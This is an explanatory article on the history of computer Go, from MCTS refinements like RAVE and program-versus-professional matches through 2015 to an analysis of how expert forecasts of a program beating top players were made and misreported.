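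The other big addition was an idea Brügmann had used in Gobble. In plain MCTS, the program learns from a playout only about the moves it chose inside the tree, so each move needs many playouts of its own. On an empty full-size board, 3,000 playouts give each first move only about eight. Brügmann got more from each playout by assuming that a good move is usually good whenever a player makes it. If Black wins a playout after taking a certain point on move 40, the win counts in favour of taking that point now.

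Gelly and Silver built this assumption into the tree and called the result rapid action value estimation, or RAVE. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* works through a small example with twelve playouts. Black began only one of them with a particular move, and lost it. Black made the same move at some point in nine playouts and won seven of them. The shared record of 7 out of 9 is a far better guide to the move's value than the single loss.

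It can still mislead, since a move that saves a group now may be worthless ten moves later. MoGo therefore used a weighted mixture of the two records, in which the shared record had the weight

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{k}{3N + k}}$$

Here N is again the number of visits to the position, and k is the number of visits at which both records count equally. With k = 1,000, the shared record has a weight of 0.88 after 100 visits, 0.5 after 1,000 and 0.18 after 10,000. The program relies at first on the quick guess from the shared record, then gradually replaces it with direct evidence. The best settings of k were 1,000 or more, so the shared record remained the better guide for many visits.

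Gelly and Silver also gave each new position in the tree starting values from an evaluation that a program had learned through self-play. These values were worth about as much as 50 playouts.

| Change to MoGo (9×9 board) | Playouts per move | Wins against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns in the playouts | 70,000 | 41% → 80% |
| RAVE | 3,000 | 24% → 50–60% |
| Learned starting values | 3,000 | 60% → 69% |
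| More playouts | 3,000 → 10,000 | 69% → 82% |
| 10 minutes per game | 20,000 to 300,000 | 92% |
| Better weighting and tuning, 10 minutes per game | 20,000 to 300,000 | 97% |

The first row comes from Wang and Gelly and the rest from Gelly and Silver, who tested against a slightly later version of GNU Go, so the results for patterns and RAVE are not directly comparable. Still, each change made a large difference on its own.

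Surprisingly, once MoGo used RAVE, the best value of c was zero, meaning no bonus for exploring. Gelly and Silver's explanation is that a move the program doesn't choose now will often turn up later in the same playout, so the program keeps gathering statistics on it anyway. They could test this thoroughly only up to tens of thousands of playouts per move, and thought the bonus might matter again with millions. *Monte Carlo Permutation Search* (2025) traces shared move statistics from Gobble through RAVE to variants that researchers still use in other games.

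### Extra processors become useful again

With MCTS, extra speed means more playouts, which improve both the estimates and the tree. Even without its patterns, MoGo won 26% of games against GNU Go with five seconds per move, 42% with twenty and 52% with sixty. Alpha-beta search, by contrast, has to complete a fixed depth before extra time helps.

Playouts are also easy to divide among processors, as Brügmann had pointed out in 1993. When Wang and Gelly had four processors work on the same tree, MoGo gained about 100 Elo points, enough to win 64% of games against the single-processor version. On a cluster, each machine grows its own tree, and the program averages the top parts of the trees from time to time.

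Adding processors helps less than making one processor faster by the same factor. A single processor can use the results of all earlier playouts to choose the next one, but when a hundred processors start playouts at once, each playout is chosen without the results of the other 99. If all the playouts ran at once, the search could not build a tree and would reduce to the plain averaging of 2003.

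### Matches and ranks, 2007 to 2011

The first wins over professionals came on the 9×9 board. In 2007 MoGo won one of three fast games against Guo Juan, a professional 5-dan. In 2009 the open-source program Fuego won an even game against Zhou Junxun, a professional 9-dan, the first such win over a top professional.

The breakthrough on the full board came on 7 August 2008 at the US Go Congress, when MoGo beat Myungwan Kim, a professional 8-dan, by 1.5 points with a nine-stone handicap. The American Go E-Journal (2008) reported that MoGo ran on 800 processors of a European supercomputer at 4.7 GHz, with a capacity of 15 trillion calculations per second. The match list on computer-go.info gives four times as many processors, probably by mistake. Kim put MoGo at "two or maybe three dan" and thought some of its moves were worthy of a 5-dan. We can infer little from the narrow margin, since a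 program that counts only wins doesn't favor moves that would win by more.

The table lists selected full-board games. The last column uses Wedd's conversion to give the amateur rank against which the program would have an even chance of winning.

| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap | Program's wins | Rank for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2008 | MoGo | Catalin Taranu, 5-dan | 9 | 0 of 1 | 2 kyu |
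| Aug 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8-dan | 9 | 1 of 1 | 1 kyu |
| Sep 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4-dan | 8 | 1 of 1 | 1 kyu |
| Sep 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8-dan | 7 | 0 of 2 | 2 dan |
| Dec 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4-dan | 7 | 1 of 1 | 1 dan |
| Feb 2009 | MoGo | Zhou Junxun, 9-dan | 7 | 1 of 4 | 2–3 dan |
| Nov 2010 | Zen | Kaori Aoba, 4-dan | 6 | 1 of 1 | 2 dan |
| Aug 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6-dan | 5 | 1 of 1 | 3–4 dan |
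| Dec 2011 | Zen | Meiko Tei, 9-dan | 6 | 1 of 1 | 3–4 dan |

These are single games or very short matches, but together they suggest a level of about 1 dan in 2008 and at least 3 dan by the end of 2011. Crazy Stone won both of its games against Aoba on an eight-core machine, so the supercomputer was not essential.

After Kim's loss, David Doshay, the programmer who had suggested the match, said that programs had gained nine stones in a year and that the next nine would "fall quickly" (GameSpot, *Pro go player beaten by AI*). But three years later programs still received a handicap of about five stones against professionals, and four was typical in matches from 2012 to 2015.

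Programs' ranks also rose on KGS, where they played many games against people. The best traditional programs had reached only 5 or 6 kyu there. In 2009 programs first held low dan ranks on the full board, starting with Zen. Zen was 4 dan when Gelly and Silver wrote, which put it in the top 5% of about 30,000 ranked players, and it reached 5 dan in 2011. Many Faces of Go had been 6 kyu as a traditional program, and it rose seven grades to 2 dan after David Fotland combined its existing knowledge with MCTS.

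KGS ranks may slightly overstate the programs' strength. In December 2010 the amateur 2-dan John Tromp played a match against Many Faces of Go, supposedly his equal, and won all four games.

The new method also spread much faster than the secret methods of the 1990s. The developers of MoGo and Crazy Stone published how their programs worked, and other programmers copied them. *Current Frontiers in Computer Go* (Rimmel, Teytaud and colleagues, 2010) found many similarities and few differences among the best programs.

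### What the programs still did badly

Most of Crazy Stone's early losses to GNU Go came from fights that were too deep for it to read but easy for GNU Go. One example is the ladder, in which the attacker threatens to capture a chain on every move, the defender has only one way to extend it, and the stones run diagonally across the board until they meet the edge or another stone. The result is certain from the start, and a beginner can read it by following the line with a finger. In September 2008 MoGo, running on a supercomputer, lost easily to Kim after chasing a chain in a ladder from move 39 to move 73, although the chain had an extra empty point next to it and could not be caught.

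Long capturing races caused similar trouble. In these races, two groups without two eyes surround each other, and whichever runs out of neighbouring empty points first is lost. A competent player can tell who will win by counting these points. In a playout, both sides often play elsewhere, so each wins the race about half the time, and the program overestimates a lost group's chance of surviving.

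Life-and-death problems that required one exact sequence were difficult for the same reason. Suppose Black can kill a white group only by answering five moves in a row correctly, and a playout picks each answer at random from four plausible points. On average, it finds the whole sequence once in 1,024 tries. The group lives in the other 1,023 playouts, so the average result makes it look safe. The killing move is often inside the group's own enclosed space, where it looks like a wasted stone. For the simplest of these shapes, MoGo's developers wrote the key points into the playouts by hand, much as programmers had done in the 1980s.

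The tree can find an exact sequence if it grows deep enough, but other fights on the board multiply the possible sequences. If two fights each take ten exchanges of moves, and the players can switch between them after any exchange, the fights can be played in 184,756 orders. RAVE helps little, because it relies on a move keeping its value whatever happens around it, which is usually false in a close fight.

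Human players could exploit these weaknesses, though less easily than before, because the new programs' randomness meant that nobody could count on the same blunder twice. Repeatable blunders had been the way to beat Handtalk with a huge handicap. Still, at a tournament in Taiwan in February 2009, every person who split a set of games with MoGo lost the first one and won the rest. Zhou Junxun described a 9×9 game in which he was shocked to find himself losing by move 11, then took his time and set a trap that MoGo fell into.

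Faster computers did little to solve this problem. If killing a group takes ten exact replies, each chosen from four plausible points, a playout gets all ten right about once in a million tries. A computer ten times as fast plays the correct sequence ten times as often, but it also plays ten times as many games in which the group lives, so the average result stays the same until the search tree reaches the end of the fight.

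## What did experts say around 2014 about when a program would beat the best players?

On 21 March 2014 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat Norimoto Yoda, a Japanese professional 9-dan, with a four-stone handicap in its favor. The game was part of the Densei-sen, a yearly exhibition in Japan in which the two finalists of a tournament for Go programs each play a professional. Crazy Stone led by eleven points near the end but lost some of them through pointless moves inside its own territory. Zen, the other finalist, lost to Yoda at the same handicap.

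Alan Levinovitz, a professor of philosophy and religion, was covering the event for *Wired*. After the game he asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom said. "But I do not like to make predictions." The article came out on 12 May 2014, according to American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on "The Mystery of Go"* (2014). Less than two years later, people were citing it as evidence that experts had thought the goal was a decade away.

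Levinovitz's question named no opponent or match format. Since Yoda had just lost, he probably meant an even game against a professional of Yoda's class, which is close to top-level play. Coulom's ten years would have ended in 2024. Levinovitz printed no reasons for the estimate, and the exhibition gave little basis for one. Crazy Stone had already beaten another 9-dan, Yoshio Ishida, with four stones in March 2013, and a year had passed without a win at a smaller handicap.

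### What others thought that spring

Levinovitz thought even ten years might prove "too optimistic". He based this partly on research by Michael Harré, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sydney, who measured how well nearby stones predict a player's next move. Moves became more predictable as players approached professional strength, then less predictable again. Harré's best guess was that the rest of the board began to influence players' choices at that level. Levinovitz wondered whether programs would get stuck at the same level and need another breakthrough as large as Monte Carlo tree search.

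This was a reasonable worry, since the playouts of the time relied heavily on small local patterns. But Harré had studied how people choose moves, which gave little evidence of how long programmers would need to solve the problem.

Levinovitz also found that programmers were almost unanimous that computers would win eventually, while many Go players were less sure. Will Lockhart, who directed a documentary about Go, called it an open question whether programs would ever beat the best players, and said that people who knew how strong professionals were had doubts.

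Two months later Schaeffer and two colleagues, who had helped to write the program Fuego, said that progress had slowed over the previous few years but that programs would "eventually" play as well as the best people. They did not name a year. Müller, one of the three, had worked on computer Go for decades and probably knew as much about it as Coulom did.

Some of the magazine's readers also made forecasts, in comments on a blog post of 26 May 2014 that quoted Coulom's answer. One agreed that "10 more years should do the trick", but found it hard to predict because so little money went into Go research. Another predicted "never". A third, Alex Lamb, asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), and guessed that this would not match the best programs. AlphaGo combined those two techniques with tree search, and it beat a professional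 in October 2015.

### Hsu's ten years, from 2007

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had been Deep Blue's chief engineer, had given the same number of years in 2007, when he was at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go*, he wrote that a world-champion-level Go machine "can be built within 10 years" by the same brute-force search that had won at chess. He knew such forecasts could be wrong. His article opens with a 1957 prediction by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, that a computer would surpass people at chess within ten years, when it actually took forty.

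Unlike Coulom, Hsu explained his reasoning. Chess programs had gained 200 to 300 rating points for every extra move they looked ahead. Deep Blue looked twelve moves ahead, and that was enough to beat Kasparov even though its evaluation formula, in Hsu's opinion, judged a single position no better than an average amateur. So Hsu wanted to search twelve moves deep in Go.

To make that feasible, Hsu proposed combining alpha-beta pruning with null-move pruning, in which the program searches as if it had given up its turn. If its position still looks good after a shallower search, it can drop that line, because the opponent must already have made a mistake. Alpha-beta pruning alone reduces the number of moves to consider each turn to about the square root of the number of legal moves, and Hsu estimated that the two methods together reduce it to about the fourth root. With 200 legal moves, that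 is fewer than four per turn. Deep Blue, which did not use null moves, had about six to consider in chess, so on these figures the Go tree would be smaller.

The program would still have to judge the position at the end of each line. Working out which groups were alive might take a further search of up to a million positions, and Hsu expected faster hardware to make this possible. A new chip could be 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue. Linking 480 of them would give at least another factor of 100, and ten years of progress in chipmaking would give a further factor of 100. Together, these would make a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue, enough for the extra search.

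The estimate of a million positions was the weakest step, because it assumed that the program could store the outcome of a local fight and reuse it throughout the search tree. Hsu admitted that a typical game has more than ten life-and-death problems at the same time and that the fate of one group can change its neighbour's. The more often that happens, the less useful the stored results are. Hsu also had a stake in the matter, as he was organising a student project to test these ideas. He ended more cautiously than he began, writing that it "remains to be seen" whether such efforts would succeed within the decade, though he "wouldn't bet against it".

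AlphaGo beat Hsu's deadline by about a year. But Hsu had said that Monte Carlo techniques "won't play a significant role" in a machine that could beat the best players, and AlphaGo was built around Monte Carlo tree search. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in its first match against a professional than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Because Hsu's argument had little to do with how AlphaGo succeeded, his prediction is weaker evidence of foresight than the date alone would suggest.

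### A hundred years, from 1997

The longest forecast came soon after Deep Blue's victory. "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go," Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a fan of the game, told The New York Times (*To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game*, 1997). He added that it might take even longer. His reason was that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of study.

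Hut was roughly right about how weak the programs were in 1997, but their weakness showed only how far they had to go. He did not estimate how fast they were improving.

The programmers in the same article gave no dates, but they explained why the problem looked so hard. David Fotland, who wrote the program Many Faces of Go, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go". He had given his program about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas, such as attacking weak groups.

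The newspaper calculated that a Go computer as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look fourteen moves ahead. It assumed only alpha-beta pruning, which leaves about $200^7$ positions to search. If Hsu's estimate for null-move pruning is right, the number falls to $200^{3.5}$, or 113 million, which Deep Blue could have searched in about half a second. The calculation therefore depended heavily on the pruning methods assumed, although neither figure includes the time needed to judge the positions.

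In *15 years ago*, the Go forum user fireproof reports finding a 2002 New York Times article in which Fotland said that, in the long run, a program could only become strong by learning from its own mistakes, and that "no one knows how to do that yet". Fotland gave no date, but his view has held up better than most of the dated forecasts, since AlphaGo improved by playing against itself.

After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the reporter who had quoted Hut in 1997 asked him for his reaction. "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction," Hut replied, in an article that the Deccan Herald reprinted. The reporter described Hut's hundred-year guess as "the prevailing wisdom" of 1997, but his original article doesn't support that. Hut was the only person in it who estimated how many years it would take, and he did not write Go programs.

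### The shorter forecasts

Some people thought Coulom was too pessimistic. Miles Brundage, who studied forecasts of AI progress, collected their views in February 2016, after the news of AlphaGo's first match but before it played Lee Sedol. At an AI conference in early 2015, Brundage had asked Michael Bowling, who led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long it would take for a program to become superhuman at Go. Bowling said five years at most.

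Brundage also passed on a report from Alex Champandard, who worked on AI for video games, that specialists at a game-AI gathering around the same time had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or others could speed up progress in Go. Brundage wrote that he and others had said on Twitter and elsewhere, well before AlphaGo's first match became public, that Coulom's pessimism wasn't justified.

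Brundage published this after the news that a program had beaten a professional, and he was arguing that the result should not have been such a shock. Optimists are easier to remember at such a moment. The Bowling conversation was private, so we have only Brundage's account. But he named the person, the occasion and the answer, and most people who cited "experts" gave less detail.

The specialists' remark about Google also makes Coulom's answer harder to interpret, because Levinovitz didn't ask whether his forecast assumed that Go programming would remain the work of individuals and small university groups or allowed for a large company joining in. If Coulom assumed the first, his forecast was never really tested, because a team of 15 to 20 people at Google DeepMind took up the problem.

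All of these were personal judgements. Hiroshi Yamashita and Nick Bostrom, by contrast, worked from the rate at which programs had improved.

### Tromp and Cook's bet

John Tromp and Darren Cook bet $1,000 on whether a program could beat Tromp, an amateur 2-dan, in even games on the full board. They settled the bet in December 2010, when Tromp beat Many Faces of Go 4–0 in a best-of-seven match.

The rerun took place on KGS in January 2012. This time the match was best of five, with 90 minutes per player plus overtime, and the program was Zen on a twelve-core computer. According to computer-go.info, Zen won 3–1.

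The result reversed in thirteen months, but not only because programs had improved. Zen was ranked three grades above Many Faces of Go on KGS, where Many Faces had been level with Tromp. At KGS's usual odds, a player three grades stronger should win about 98% of games, so Tromp did rather well to win one. One game proves little, but it fits the suspicion that KGS ranks overstated how strong programs were.

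The bet has no direct bearing on when a program would beat the best players, because a 2-dan is about seven stones below a top professional. But it is a useful example of a forecast with clear terms. The opponent, board, handicap and stake were all fixed, and anyone could see who had won. Whoever backed the program in 2010 was too early by about a year. Coulom's forecast was less clear, so how far off he was depends on what he meant.

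### How one guess became "experts said a decade"

The website Big Think published a digest of Levinovitz's article that changed Coulom's "maybe ten years" to "Experts predict that computer dominance in Go remains at least 10 years out". The digest attributed one man's guess to several experts, made ten years a minimum, and left out his reluctance to predict. It also gave a reason Coulom had not given, namely that top professionals' moves become less predictable as the game goes on. This was a garbled version of Harré's finding, which compared weaker players with stronger ones.

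Confusion about the goal could also make programs look further along than they were. A blog post, *Notch one more for computers*, took Crazy Stone's win over Ishida to mean that computers had overtaken humans in yet another field, although Crazy Stone had started that game with four extra stones.

The claim reached its widest audience in January 2016, when Google DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion and a professional 2-dan, by five games to none. In the journal Nature, Silver and colleagues called this a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". They cited a survey of games by Schaeffer from 2000, a survey of computer Go by Müller from 2002, and Levinovitz's article. The two surveys were more than thirteen years old by the time of the match, and a ten-year forecast in either would have pointed to about 2010 or 2012. Levinovitz's article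 was therefore the paper's only source for how distant the goal seemed shortly before AlphaGo, and in it only Coulom and Hsu had given a number of years. Hsu's ten years would have ended in 2017.

The Nature paper also applied the ten-year estimate to an easier goal, beating a professional of any rank, whereas Levinovitz had asked his question after a game against a 9-dan. Fan Hui was a professional 2-dan, about two and a third stones weaker than a 9-dan on Wedd's scale. Someone who expected a program to beat a 9-dan in ten years would presumably have expected one to beat Fan Hui sooner, so the change made AlphaGo look further ahead of expectations than it was.

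*AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016), the announcement on Google's research blog, came out the day before the journal issue and gave a different version of the prediction. According to the post, experts had predicted that it would take at least another ten years for a computer to beat "one of the world's elite group of Go professionals". This is closer to what Coulom was asked, but AlphaGo had not yet beaten such a player, and its match with Lee Sedol was still six weeks away. Neither the blog post nor the paper's summary named any expert, and most readers saw only those. Elon Musk said around this time that many experts in the field had thought AI was ten years away from such a win.

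Still, the surprise was real. Jon Diamond, who had programmed Go in the 1970s and was now president of the British Go Association, called AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". Brundage agreed that the result had surprised some AI experts and that Coulom knew the subject well.

### Was there a consensus?

Brundage knew of no rigorous effort to survey experts on this question before AlphaGo's first match, and no systematic survey from that period has turned up since. The surviving evidence is a handful of remarks, most of them made to journalists, about slightly different goals. A survey would have asked a defined group of people the same question and recorded all of their answers.

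Those remarks don't show a consensus on ten years. Programmers do seem to have agreed that machines would eventually win, if Levinovitz's impression was right. Coulom, a leading Go programmer, guessed about ten years when pressed in 2014, and Hsu had given the same figure seven years earlier. Bowling allowed five years at most, and Fuego's developers gave no date. Some well-informed people thought Coulom's guess was too long.

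The table measures errors from March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Hsu and Bowling gave deadlines, so they were right if the win came earlier, and their entries show how much time was left. If Coulom meant a win against any professional, AlphaGo achieved that in October 2015, and his error is about half a year larger.

| Who and when | Forecast | Implied year | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut, July 1997 | Perhaps a hundred years, maybe longer | 2097 or later | At least 81 years too late |
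| Feng-hsiung Hsu, 2007 | Within 10 years | 2017 at the latest | None; about 1 year to spare |
| Rémi Coulom, March 2014 | "Maybe ten years" | 2024 | 8 years too late |
| Alan Levinovitz, May 2014 | Ten years may be too optimistic | Perhaps after 2024 | 8 years or more too late |
| Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, July 2014 | "Eventually" | None | Cannot be calculated |
| Michael Bowling, early 2015 | Five years at most | 2020 at the latest | None; about 4 years to spare |

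## What date did the record of past games point to?

A forecaster in 2014 could have extrapolated the trend instead of relying on intuition, by measuring how fast programs had improved and assuming they would continue at the same rate. This required knowing only how far programs still had to go and how many stones they gained per year. The distance was fairly well known by then, but estimates of the rate ranged from zero to one and a half stones a year, depending on which games one compared.

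### Grace's stone a year

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, published the fullest collection of data in December 2013. In that report, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) concluded that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Several data sets gave roughly that figure, though each had a different weakness.

For the 1990s, Grace used the Ing challenges. She plotted the handicap in each attempt and marked whether the program won, so the strength of the best programs should lie between the wins and the losses. She estimated that programs gained slightly under a stone a year, but called the progress jumpy. The record fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change in three others. This was partly because the prizes were mostly two stones apart, so a gain of one stone did not show. The estimated rate also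 depends on where the series ends. The handicap fell by six stones in the six years between Goliath's win in 1991 and Handtalk's in 1997, but including the three years of failure at nine stones lowers the rate from one stone a year to two thirds. But the young opponents got stronger over the decade, so the handicaps understate the gain.

For recent years Grace used the KGS rank of the program Zen. This is better evidence than the Ing matches, which were only three games each, because the server calculates ranks from games against many users. She averaged Zen's rank during tournaments in each month and found that it rose by close to one dan a year from 2009 to 2013. As a check, she used a list on the Go wiki Sensei's Library of when each program first held a rank for at least 20 rated games in a row, which also showed a gain of about a stone a year. But owners could run their programs on any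 computer and tended to use bigger ones for important tournaments, so the ranks reflect both better programs and better machines.

Even this series gives a different rate depending on the year it ends. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), a blog post written just after Zen beat John Tromp, lists Zen at 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. Four grades in three years is faster than the rate Grace found with another year of data. A reader later commented that progress seemed to have slowed. Other readers thought that a 5-dan on KGS was only about a 3-dan in European tournaments, and the author accepted this as reasonable. If they were right, Zen was two stones further from the top than its rank suggested, which adds two years at Grace's rate.

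The figures for the 1980s and much of the 1990s are educated guesses from Sensei's Library and David Fotland. Fotland warned that they were poor, because programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no proper ratings. The thirty-year average of a stone a year also combines a slow period with a very fast one. Müller put the best programs at perhaps 5 kyu throughout 1990 to 2005, and by 2012 they were nine or ten grades stronger.

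### What faster computers were worth

Grace also tried to work out how much of the gain came from hardware. She relied on two experiments that gave a program increasing numbers of playouts per move and measured its rating against other programs. Baudiš and Gailly did this in 2011 with their program Pachi. Dailey had done it in 2008 with MoGo and a much weaker program, FatMan. He started MoGo at 64 playouts and FatMan at 1,024, which made them about equal, and then kept doubling both numbers.

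In the middle of the range, each doubling of playouts added roughly 100 Elo points, and the gain shrank as the number of playouts grew. Pachi gained less still when the extra playouts came from a cluster of machines without fast shared memory. These ratings come from games between programs, which tend to have the same weaknesses, so a human who knows how to exploit a long capturing race might notice less of an improvement.

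Grace judged that hardware could account for around half of all progress in Go. I think this is too high for the years after 2006, partly because of her own estimate that each doubling of hardware adds 100 points. If processors double in speed every two years, that is 50 points a year. A stone is worth about 230 points at dan level, so faster processors would add about a fifth of a stone a year. Among weaker players, where a grade is worth about 148 points, they would add about a third of a grade. Match results also support this view. MoGo needed 800 processors to beat Myungwan Kim with a nine-stone handicap in 2008, while Zen beat a 9-dan with a four-stone handicap in 2012 on four PCs with a total of 22 cores.

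One forecast did use hardware alone. *How long until a computer beats a pro*, a message to a computer Go mailing list, sets out a calculation that its writer had made in August 2008, just after Kim's loss:

1. A MoGo programmer had said that doubling the computation gave a 63% win rate against the version without it, and that this seemed to hold as computers grew.
2. The writer took 63% to be worth about half a stone, so a full stone needed four times the computing power.
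3. Processors take about four years to become four times as fast.
4. Kim thought that MoGo would be a hard opponent at eight stones, so eight stones remained. That made 32 years, or 2040.

The second step was generous. A 63% win rate is a lead of 92 Elo points, or 0.4 of a stone at dan level. With that figure, the forecast becomes about 40 years. The forecast also left out improvements in programming. By its rule, programs should have gained about one and a half stones between August 2008 and March 2014, but they gained more than five.

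### Four stones, four years running

The matches against professionals show how strong programs were when Coulom made his guess. The table lists the full-board games from 2012 to 2015 in computer-go.info's match list in which a professional 9-dan gave a program a handicap of three to five stones. It leaves out a Taiwanese event in November 2012 because the list does not show which professional played which program.

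| Date | Professional 9-dan | Program | Handicap | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2012 | Masaki Takemiya | Zen | 5 | Program |
| Mar 2012 | Masaki Takemiya | Zen | 4 | Program |
| Jun 2012 | Zhou Junxun | Zen | 4 | Program |
| Mar 2013 | Yoshio Ishida | Crazy Stone | 4 | Program |
| Mar 2013 | Yoshio Ishida | Zen | 4 | Professional |
| Mar 2014 | Norimoto Yoda | Crazy Stone | 4 | Program |
| Mar 2014 | Norimoto Yoda | Zen | 4 | Professional |
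| Mar 2015 | Cho Chikun | DolBaram | 4 | Program |
| Mar 2015 | Cho Chikun | Crazy Stone | 3 | Professional |
| 2015 | Zhou Junxun | Zen | 4 | Professional |
| 2015 | Zhou Junxun | Aya | 5 | Program |

At four stones the programs won five games and lost three. They won both games in 2012 and one of two in each of the next three years, which shows no sign of improvement. The organisers usually set the handicap at four, so a program strong enough to play at three would rarely have had the chance. But such a program should have won most of its games at four, and after 2012 the programs won only half.

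Games without a handicap give a similar result. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German amateur 6-dan, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015. A player who wins one game in four is about 0.8 of a grade weaker than the opponent, which puts both programs a little above 5 dan, with no improvement between 2014 and 2015.

Lower-ranked professionals sometimes did better than the 9-dans, which shows how noisy these handicap results are. In 2015 the professional 1-dan Yu Li-Chun gave Zen four stones and won. Taken alone, that game would put Zen below amateur 3 dan. In November 2015 Lian Xiao, a professional 7-dan, beat DolBaram while giving it four stones, then five, and lost when he gave it six.

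The flat stretch is also suspect because the first win at a new level is often a lucky one, so a list of the smallest handicaps at which programs have won tends to overstate their usual strength. MoGo beat Zhou Junxun with seven stones in February 2009. More than a year later Olivier Teytaud, one of its developers, told Shotwell (2010), in *MoGo, Many Faces of Go, Fuego and Zen*, that nobody had reproduced the result and that he thought seven stones were still too hard against top professionals. Zen's win over Takemiya may also have come early. In that case programs improved slowly from 2012 to 2014 while the record did not change.

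Games between programs could have settled this, since a server can collect thousands of them. But CGOS, the main server for such games, was not running from 2012 to 2015 (Yamashita 2020, *CGOS max rating graph*). Yamashita's graph of the best rating at each date shows slow progress up to 2012 and a big jump on the full board in 2016, but it has no data for the years between, which a forecaster needed.

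### From a rate to a date

Crazy Stone's win over Yoda in March 2014 put the program at about 5½ on Wedd's scale, 3½ stones short of a top professional's 9. At Grace's rate of one stone a year, programs would have closed that gap in about September 2017, a year and a half after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Coulom's estimate of ten years implies a gain of only about a third of a stone a year.

Other parts of the record give other dates. Each row below shows the rate of improvement between two games, based on the levels they imply, and the date when the program would reach level 9 if that rate continued from the later game.

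| First game | Last game | Stones gained | Stones per year | Gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handtalk, Nov 1997 | Crazy Stone, Mar 2014 | 10 | 0.6 | End of 2019 |
| MoGo, Aug 2008 | Crazy Stone, Mar 2014 | 5.3 | 0.9 | Late 2017 |
| MoGo, Aug 2008 | Zen, Aug 2011 | 3.3 | 1.1 | Mid-2016 |
| MoGo, Aug 2008 | Zen, Mar 2012 | 5.3 | 1.5 | Mid-2014 |
| Zen, Mar 2012 | Crazy Stone, Mar 2014 | 0 | 0 | Never |

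The projected date depends on which games are counted. A forecaster who started with MoGo and stopped in March 2012 would have expected a program to beat the best players within two and a half years. Two years later, the games from the Takemiya game onward showed no improvement, so they gave no date. Hardly any programmer believed that programs had stopped improving for good, so anyone who looked only at those recent games had to get a rate of improvement from somewhere else.

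The dates are also uncertain because each game measures a program's strength imprecisely. The 2011 figure comes from one game, in which Zen beat the professional 6-dan Kozo Hayashi with five stones. If Zen was one stone weaker than that win suggests, the date in the third row moves from mid-2016 to the end of 2019. If it was one stone stronger, the date moves to late 2014.

Someone who had just watched the programs play a third year of matches at four stones could reasonably have made Coulom's ten-year forecast. If the Takemiya result made Zen look 0.7 of a stone stronger than it was, programs gained 0.7 of a stone in the two years up to Yoda's game. At that pace, the remaining 3½ stones would take ten years. To forecast a much earlier date, one had to believe that the faster pace of 2008 to 2012 would return.

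### Yamashita's four years and Bostrom's decade

Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the program Aya, made his forecast in 2011, near the end of the period of fast improvement. According to Brundage's essay of February 2016, Yamashita extended the trend and predicted that programs would overtake the best people in four years, in 2015. That was within about a year of AlphaGo's win over Lee, closer than any of the dated guesses from 2014. Brundage doesn't give the calculation. Starting from Zen's level in August 2011, programs would have had to improve by about 1.4 stones a year to meet that date, close to their pace between MoGo's win in 2008 and Zen's in 2012.

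Progress then fell behind the trend Yamashita had extrapolated. In March 2015, when the four years he had forecast were nearly over, Cho Chikun could still give Crazy Stone a three-stone handicap and win. AlphaGo closed the gap at about the time Yamashita had forecast, but it used neural networks and far more computing power than the programs whose progress he had measured. Like Hsu, Yamashita predicted the date much better than the method.

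Brundage acknowledges the slowdown in KGS ranks and thinks it would probably have led Yamashita to push his date back if he had repeated his extrapolation in early 2015. Brundage doubts that any such extrapolation would have given a wait of ten years or more. He is right about the longer windows in the table, but the years since 2012 give a far longer wait or none that can be calculated.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, reported that the Zen programs had reached 6 dan in fast games by 2012, and that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year. If this continued, he wrote, they "might beat the human world champion in about a decade".

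The date depends on the program's starting rank and the world champion's rank, as well as the rate of improvement. A program that was 6 dan in 2012 and gained one dan a year would reach 9 dan in 2015. Zen was about 5 dan in slower games, and starting from that rank adds a year. At the same rate, a program starting at 6 dan would need a decade to catch the world champion only if the champion were 16 dan.

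Bostrom does not explain how he got ten years, but he may have counted the ten steps from amateur 6 dan to 7 dan and then through the nine professional grades. If so, he mistakenly treated a professional grade as equal to an amateur one, when it is worth only about a third of a stone. Either way, his decade should not count as independent support for Coulom's, because the data he cited pointed to about 2015 or 2016, while his estimate was closer to 2022.

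### Are the last stones as easy as the first?

All of these calculations make the questionable assumption that going from 8 dan to 9 dan takes no longer than going from 2 dan to 3 dan. Wedd's graph page, also on computer-go.info, lists equal stones as an assumption.

A stone is worth more Elo points among strong players than among weak ones. A program improving by 148 points a year would gain a full stone a year among kyu players, but only two thirds of a stone from 2 dan upward, where a stone is worth about 226 points. At that pace, gaining the 3½ stones that remained in March 2014 would have taken until about the middle of 2019. But programs had gained stones much faster at dan level after 2008 than at kyu level in the 1990s, because the new search method affected their progress far more than the rising number of points per stone.

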